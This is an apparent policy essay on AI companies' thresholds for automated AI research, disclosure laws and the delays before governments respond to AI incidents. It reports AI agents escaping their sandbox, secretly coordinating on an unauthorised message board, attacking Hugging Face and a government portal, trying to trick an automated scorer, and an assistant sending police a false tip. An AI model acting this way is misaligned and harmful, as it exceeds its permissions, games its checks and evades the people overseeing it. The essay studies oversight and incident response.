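| Company | Threshold | How the company measures it | Who decides | What follows |
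|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research staff, or automation doubles the pace of progress | No fixed test; a risk report every three to six months sets out the evidence | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger security, full logs of critical development work, alignment checks and outside review; no automatic pause |
| OpenAI | Critical: an AI agent surpasses human research scientists, or a new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Capability tests and the speed of model improvement | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
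| Google DeepMind | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or could do the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost | Early-warning tests that raise an alert before a model reaches the level | Internal safety councils | Better protection of model weights, and a reviewed safety argument that also covers large-scale internal use |

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In its example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so "effective" computing, the product of the two, grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If the supply of computing still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which would normally take three years. Algorithmic research therefore has to go three times as fast for the overall pace to double.

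Version 3.4 also excludes a case that an early-warning system should include, in which AI doubles the pace of progress but other factors offset the gain. Suppose a capability index never rose by more than 15 points a year before AI contributed much to research, and that a chip shortage would now reduce this to 7 without AI's contribution. If AI keeps the index rising by 15, it has more than doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed until the index rose by 30 points a year. The company reasons that other factors might keep offsetting AI's contribution. But if the shortage ended, progress could speed up sharply without any further improvement in AI.

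*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold comes much too late. Seven months at five times the normal pace would bring 35 months' worth of progress, close to the essay's estimate of about three years. The essay also objects that OpenAI defines neither a "generational" improvement nor "several months". Both criticisms are fair. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, a company with that acceleration would be at Anthropic's threshold but less than halfway to OpenAI's.

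A lower threshold would give more notice. OpenAI has one that is reached when AI helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer assistant would. Anthropic used to have one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no such threshold, although the company says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured ones.

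### Why crossing the threshold doesn't stop Anthropic

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter, committing the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers and a strong argument that models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because, if careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace.

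Anthropic's policy still commits it to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally dangerous model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has good safeguards and that Anthropic's own are worse. Neither is likely to apply soon, because OpenAI's models are close behind Anthropic's and a single such competitor with poor safeguards would release Anthropic from the second commitment. The policy allows Anthropic to pause in other circumstances but doesn't require it to.

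### What the laws require

GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for regulation in the EU, California and New York. The resulting laws largely require companies to write a safety policy and follow it, and let them set their own capability thresholds.

| Rule | What triggers it | What companies must provide | To whom and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Notice that the model qualifies; risk assessments; reports of serious incidents | European Commission, within two weeks of passing the limit or learning that the model will; incidents without undue delay |
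| EU code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | A company signs it | A safety framework, a report on each model, and estimates of when models will reach the next risk tier | The EU's AI Office; model report normally by release; first incident report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; the strictest duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | A public safety framework, reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | Internal-use summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
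| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar limits on computing and revenue | A public safety framework and incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |

There is no comparable federal statute. Biden's reporting order is no longer in effect, and the White House's cyber reviews are voluntary. According to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), Senators Thune and Klobuchar planned in July to move a bill right after the August recess, but American AI legislation was still largely stalled after the November elections.

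In January, CSET found that transparency laws did not require indicators of AI research automation, and this is still largely true. The EU code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when identifying risks, and companies might mention it in California's summaries of internal use. But no company has to regularly report a standard figure, such as the share of its research that AI leads. That share rose steeply at Anthropic between February and August, but the rise did not change the company's legal duties.

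The companies' compliance documents reflect the gap. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the California and EU rules. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It has no tier for self-improvement, though the loss-of-control tier may cover part of that risk. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so violating its own scaling policy would not automatically violate California law.

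Another weakness is that most legal deadlines start from a training run, a release or an incident. When a company concludes that its models have become dangerously good at AI research, there has usually been no incident and there may have been no release. The EU code comes closest to covering this case, because signatories must update a model's report when new evidence seriously undermines their argument that the model is safe.

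### Anthropic's research threshold in 2026

In February, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this judgment relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the company's models had saturated most of its autonomy tests. A survey this small can rule out very little. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job, up to 17% of all staff might disagree, at the 95% confidence level.

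METR (2026) published its assessment on 8 May. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July and judged the speedup from AI to be less than twofold. According to a summary on the brokerage site Webull, the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It still rated the risk as low and the threshold as not met.

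In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Because the estimate was so close to two and the margin of error was many times larger than the gap, either answer was defensible, but treating "not met" as an all-clear was much less defensible.

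METR also reviewed the report's argument about misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that this risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This makes the research threshold more important, because an argument based on limited capability weakens as capability grows.

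Anthropic's position then changed within two weeks, and the public learned of it from the company's prospectus, the document that American securities law requires for investors when a company prepares to sell shares. Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one a forecast.

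Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. The year's most important notice about automated AI research therefore came in a filing made under a law written to protect investors. The filing gave officials little useful information, since it did not say which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic also stopped METR from publishing material that included forecasts for future models.

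METR thinks the threshold may already have been crossed by 15 July, 118 days before 10 November. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon more than doubles in that period. Anthropic deserves some credit for accepting expected progress as grounds for concluding that the threshold had been crossed, because waiting for the benchmark trend to confirm it would have taken even longer.

What followed is less clear. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from about 19 November that the company had activated part of its policy. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and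 security could keep up with development. The policy does not require such a pause, and a company that pauses releases can still use its newest models for its own research, the activity the threshold covers.

There is also no clear deadline for a fuller explanation. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but it's unclear whether a finding about future models triggers that deadline. The next regular risk report is due by February 2027.

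### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company's models appeared to be at the Critical level, where it had pledged to pause development. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only as High. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) then announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter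 security rules, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and said it would have government agencies test the model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also described monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

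This response was real and fast, but narrower than a general halt. Some Astra training and evaluation already met the new rules and could continue, while many other Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI itself decided which work was safe enough to resume. By October, outside researchers were already testing GPT-6 Astra.

Independent evidence came on 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it. The institute believes the result supports the Critical rating for both newer models. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and an error in the set-up had given them extra access at the start. Still,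 Sol's failures are evidence of a jump in capability between Sol and the newer models, and they make OpenAI's lower rating of Sol more credible. They can't show what the agents in the July attack could do.

The institute's report appeared 116 days after OpenAI's announcement. A government that had waited for it before preparing would have lost nearly four months.

OpenAI and Anthropic also place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the company's threshold. In August, Anthropic treated its own threshold as unmet because it did not believe that its research had doubled in speed. Under OpenAI's standard, METR's finding that a July crossing was plausible would have been enough to trigger Anthropic's plans. That standard causes more false alarms, which is acceptable when the first response is extra security and monitoring.

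### Training compute or capability

Computing limits are useful to regulators because a company knows how large a training run will be before it starts, so the EU can require notice of a model that does not exist yet. A count of operations is also hard to dispute, whereas Anthropic and METR could examine the same private data and remain unsure whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

But a fixed limit on training compute covers less and less as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, a capability that first takes 10^26 operations needs only 10^25 after about two years (ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1). A new developer could then reproduce it without coming under California's law. After another two years, it would take only 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's limit. These limits also don't count the compute that agents use when they do research,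 so they can't show how much AI research is automated.

Compute can still help decide when to test. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of post-training improvements. At the normal rate in Anthropic's example, ninefold a year, fourfold growth takes 7.6 months. If the pace of progress doubles, it takes 3.8 months. Tests on this kind of schedule become more frequent as progress speeds up, while Anthropic's current schedule of one report every three to six months does not adjust.

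The two kinds of threshold work best in sequence. Training compute can determine which companies have to test and report, and the test results can then determine which safeguards they need. Current law identifies those companies reasonably well but leaves most decisions about safeguards to them.

### Who should judge whether a company has crossed its threshold

A company has obvious reasons to find that it has not crossed a threshold, since a crossing can bring costs, delays and political attention. Anthropic had to make its decision while preparing to sell shares. According to the essay on OpenAI's red line, in the published assessment of GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside evaluator had tested. Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

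Under Anthropic's current rules, however, a full external review is compulsory only if the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and then redacts important parts of the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, can also request one. Anthropic therefore gave METR access in the autumn largely by choice, and it could have vetoed the misalignment review, although it removed nothing from it.

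Some of the evidence also favours the companies. Both declared a crossing, or a possible one, when no regulator had required it, and OpenAI did so within a day of reaching its conclusion. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared 113 days after the date it covered, so waiting for outsiders to confirm every crossing would slow the response.

It would make sense to let a company that believes it has crossed a threshold declare this at once, without anyone's permission. If it believes it is just below the threshold, an independent evaluator with access to the same data should have to agree, and until then the company should act as if it had crossed. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to begin its additional safeguards in August, and METR's later doubts would have been a reason to keep them.

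## Using companies, outside experts and the public to shorten the delay

A company that declares a crossed threshold at once removes one delay, but several others remain before a government measure takes effect. The response lag has five steps:

response lag = detection + disclosure + interpretation + decision + implementation.

*Detection* ends when someone notices a change. *Disclosure* ends when they tell the outsiders who need to know, and *interpretation* ends when those outsiders understand what the change means. *Decision* ends when an authority chooses a measure, and *implementation* ends when the measure takes effect. If some steps overlap, the total delay is shorter than the sum of their lengths. No single group has the information and authority needed for all five steps.

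| Step | What it needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Signs of a change | AI companies (logs and test results); security defenders (intrusions and unpatched flaws); employers and unions (changes in tasks, hiring and pay) |
| Disclosure | Willingness to tell others | AI companies, their staff, and organisations that AI systems have harmed |
| Interpretation | Expertise and independence | Independent evaluators and government institutes, if companies give them access |
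| Decision | Legal authority, and a view of which risks are acceptable | Ministers, legislators and regulators; the public |
| Implementation | Power to change what happens | AI companies, security defenders, employers, enforcement agencies and courts |

### From the Hugging Face attack to a lawsuit

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revealed what OpenAI's agents could do, though it was an incident rather than a test result, and its dates are public. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another set up a shared message board on 8 July and began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July. Forlini (2026) gives the later dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in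 on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

State governments began to respond before outsiders had finished investigating. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, and Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena around the end of the month. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked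 adequate safeguards*, 2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

| Step | Event that ended it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (from 11 July) | 20 July: OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible | 9 |
| Disclosure | 21 July: OpenAI says so publicly | 1 |
| Interpretation | 26 August: OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 36 |
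| Decision | 16 November: California sues | 82 |
| Implementation | None yet: the suit binds OpenAI only if a court rules against it or the two sides settle | Unfinished |

The decision was the longest stage, taking 82 of the 128 days. Some of that time was unavoidable, because a state needs evidence that will stand up in court. But several authorities were investigating the same company separately, and a shared record of the facts could have saved them some repeated work.

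Detection took only nine days, but Wijk and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, agents compromised the company's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face and before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. There had also been earlier signs, as OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Even counting from 31 May, 50 days passed before OpenAI discovered the attack. The company has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

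KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been expecting. If AI companies searched their own logs whenever a victim published such a notice, OpenAI might have identified its agents up to four days sooner.

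OpenAI first said that the agents had expected to find the answers to their test on Hugging Face. But during the weeks of interpretation, METR found that the agents could already generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. A company that responded to the first account by hiding its answers better would not have removed that motive.

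### Months before the people affected knew

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic told them. Anthropic did so on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic published its account two days later.

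Detection took longest in this case. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, detection took at least 62 days, and Anthropic told the police within 19 days of discovering the tip. The website had kept the tip, marked as spam, but nothing had alerted the police that an AI had written it. Companies could make such cases easier to trace by having test agents identify themselves in whatever they submit.

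A disclosure can also stall after the company sends it. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that held aggregate statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Lowy Institute's *The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet* reports that OpenAI notified the government three months later by emailing an agency's general inbox, where the message sat unopened for five days. Officials said there was no evidence that the agent had reached personal medical records. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that the company should have notified the authorities immediately, before it knew every detail. A named contact would have made the five-day wait easy to avoid.

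Preparing for outside review can help a company find incidents it missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's review, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January, at least six months earlier. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found no others as serious.

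### What each arrangement can speed up

International expert groups mainly help with interpretation, by giving officials in many countries a common account of the evidence so that they needn't argue about basic facts when a crisis comes. They are too slow to give early warning, however. The OECD's expert group commented on scenarios whose evidence was about four months old at publication. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon more than doubles in four months. The *International AI Safety Report* involves more than 100 experts and appears yearly, although its two updates in autumn 2025 shortened the wait. There is little evidence that either project changed a government's decision.

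Public engagement is more useful at the decision step, because many choices depend on which risks people will accept. The UK's scenarios could be used to ask them. People can say whether faster medical progress would justify large job losses, or how much monitoring of AI users would be acceptable, without understanding a benchmark. If officials ask before a crisis, they will know which measures the public is likely to support. But the public can't tell them whether an indicator has crossed its threshold, and there is little evidence so far that such exercises have sped up action on AI.

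Pre-release testing agreements let a government institute test a model and interpret the results before customers can use the model. The agreements also need to cover models that a company uses only internally. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. An agreement that took effect only when a company planned a release would not have covered that model.

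Confidential reporting could speed up disclosure by easing companies' fear of helping competitors. If an agency publishes only industry totals, at least three companies have to contribute, because with two, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Totals and averages can also hide the change that matters most. Suppose AI leads 26% of the research at one company and 10% at two others of the same size. If the first company's share jumps to 60%, the industry average rises only from 15% to 27%. The agency therefore needs each company's figure, even if the public sees only the average.

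Standing forecasting panels can respond quickly because their members and questions are already in place. Their forecasts also record what informed people expected, which is useful even when a panel underestimates AI progress. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, forecast an 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 that models reached about eight months early. A surprise that large is a good reason to review any plan that relied on the slower forecast, without waiting for the next yearly report.

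The clearest changes in behaviour followed outside scrutiny of particular incidents. Anthropic widened its search after preparing data for METR. After the Medicare intrusion, Australia set up a taskforce to review its arrangements for AI-driven attacks.

### Objections to involving more people

One reasonable objection is that consensus is slow, and the early history of COVID-19 partly supports it. On 30 December 2019, ProMED, an open service where health workers and others share news of outbreaks, published a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after its expert committee had met and failed to agree. Wide participation may have helped with detection, but the decision still took a month. Even the help with detection is uncertain, because the Wuhan health authorities issued their own notice the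 day after the ProMED report.

Research on financial stability doesn't settle the matter either. Drehmann and Juselius tested how early different indicators warn of a banking crisis, not whether larger committees respond sooner. Given such thin evidence, a sensible compromise is to let many people report signs of trouble but give one official the power to decide. Expert groups can then report on a fixed date and record any disagreements, instead of waiting for everyone to agree.

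Companies can also dominate the process. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected their judgement calls during editing. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes it.

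A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* found OpenAI's terms far too restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested requiring this by law for sufficiently severe incidents. That seems right for serious cases, because a company that has caused harm shouldn't decide which part of the event outsiders may examine. Public funding would also remove the need for free credits.

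Faster reports will contain more mistakes. METR's team had about 285 transcripts when it first visited OpenAI from 29 to 31 July, and received a much larger set in mid-August after pointing out the gaps. Until its last visit, the team thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was part of an agent's name. The team also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that Sol had misled it. METR has since proposed narrower initial investigations that would establish basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full inquiry could follow, with access to the models, complete transcripts, staff and training data. An early report is useful if it lists what the investigators don't yet know.

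The public's lack of technical knowledge is less of an objection for detection, because people only have to report what they saw. Open-source volunteers know how many security flaws they have left unpatched, and a union may hear that a firm has stopped hiring trainees long before it shows up in national statistics. Specialists can then check whether AI is the cause.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Avoiding such exposure is a good reason to delay publishing technical details, but not to delay telling the victims or the government. Companies may also fear that openness will lead to lawsuits. When KQED reported on the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that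 their models had escaped containment, but other developers' models may have done so too. Lower penalties for companies that report incidents promptly, and higher ones for those that conceal them, would encourage disclosure.

### A routine with deadlines

The routine below is for one national government and assigns each question to a person who must answer it. "Government institute" means a body such as the UK's AISI or the American CAISI.

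| When | Who acts or meets | Data | Who must answer, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of finding a serious incident | The company phones the affected organisation and a duty officer at the government institute | What happened, when, and what the company doesn't yet know | The duty officer confirms receipt the same day |
| Within 14 days of that call | Independent evaluators, with public funding | Logs, staff interviews and the models involved | The evaluators publish the basic facts, then a full report within 60 days |
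| Every month | The government institute (chair), evaluators, security defenders and a national statistician; companies answer questions but have no vote | Time horizons, the share of research that AI leads, defects that escaped review, open-weight lag, adoption and incidents | Companies answer written questions within 10 days |
| Every three months | The monthly group, with employers, unions, forecasters and a panel of citizens | Changes in tasks and hiring, forecasts compared with results, and the cost of each prepared measure | The responsible minister publishes a decision to act, prepare or wait within 30 days |

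Fourteen days is demanding but realistic, since METR completed its first visit ten days after OpenAI took responsibility. Monthly meetings are frequent enough for the indicators. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 21% between meetings. That is well within the usual margin of error, so a group that met weekly would mostly discuss noise. Over three months the time horizon grows by about 78%, enough to make a quarterly decision out of date before the next one. The monthly group therefore needs the power to call the minister's meeting early. When an indicator crosses a threshold, the deadlines attached to that threshold should apply instead.

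For every serious incident, the chair should record the date each of the five steps ended, and publish the results once a year. Unannounced drills would also help. A company could send the duty officer a realistic but harmless warning, and the government could time how long it took to reach the minister. Such a drill might have exposed the problem with Australia's general inbox before a real warning arrived there.
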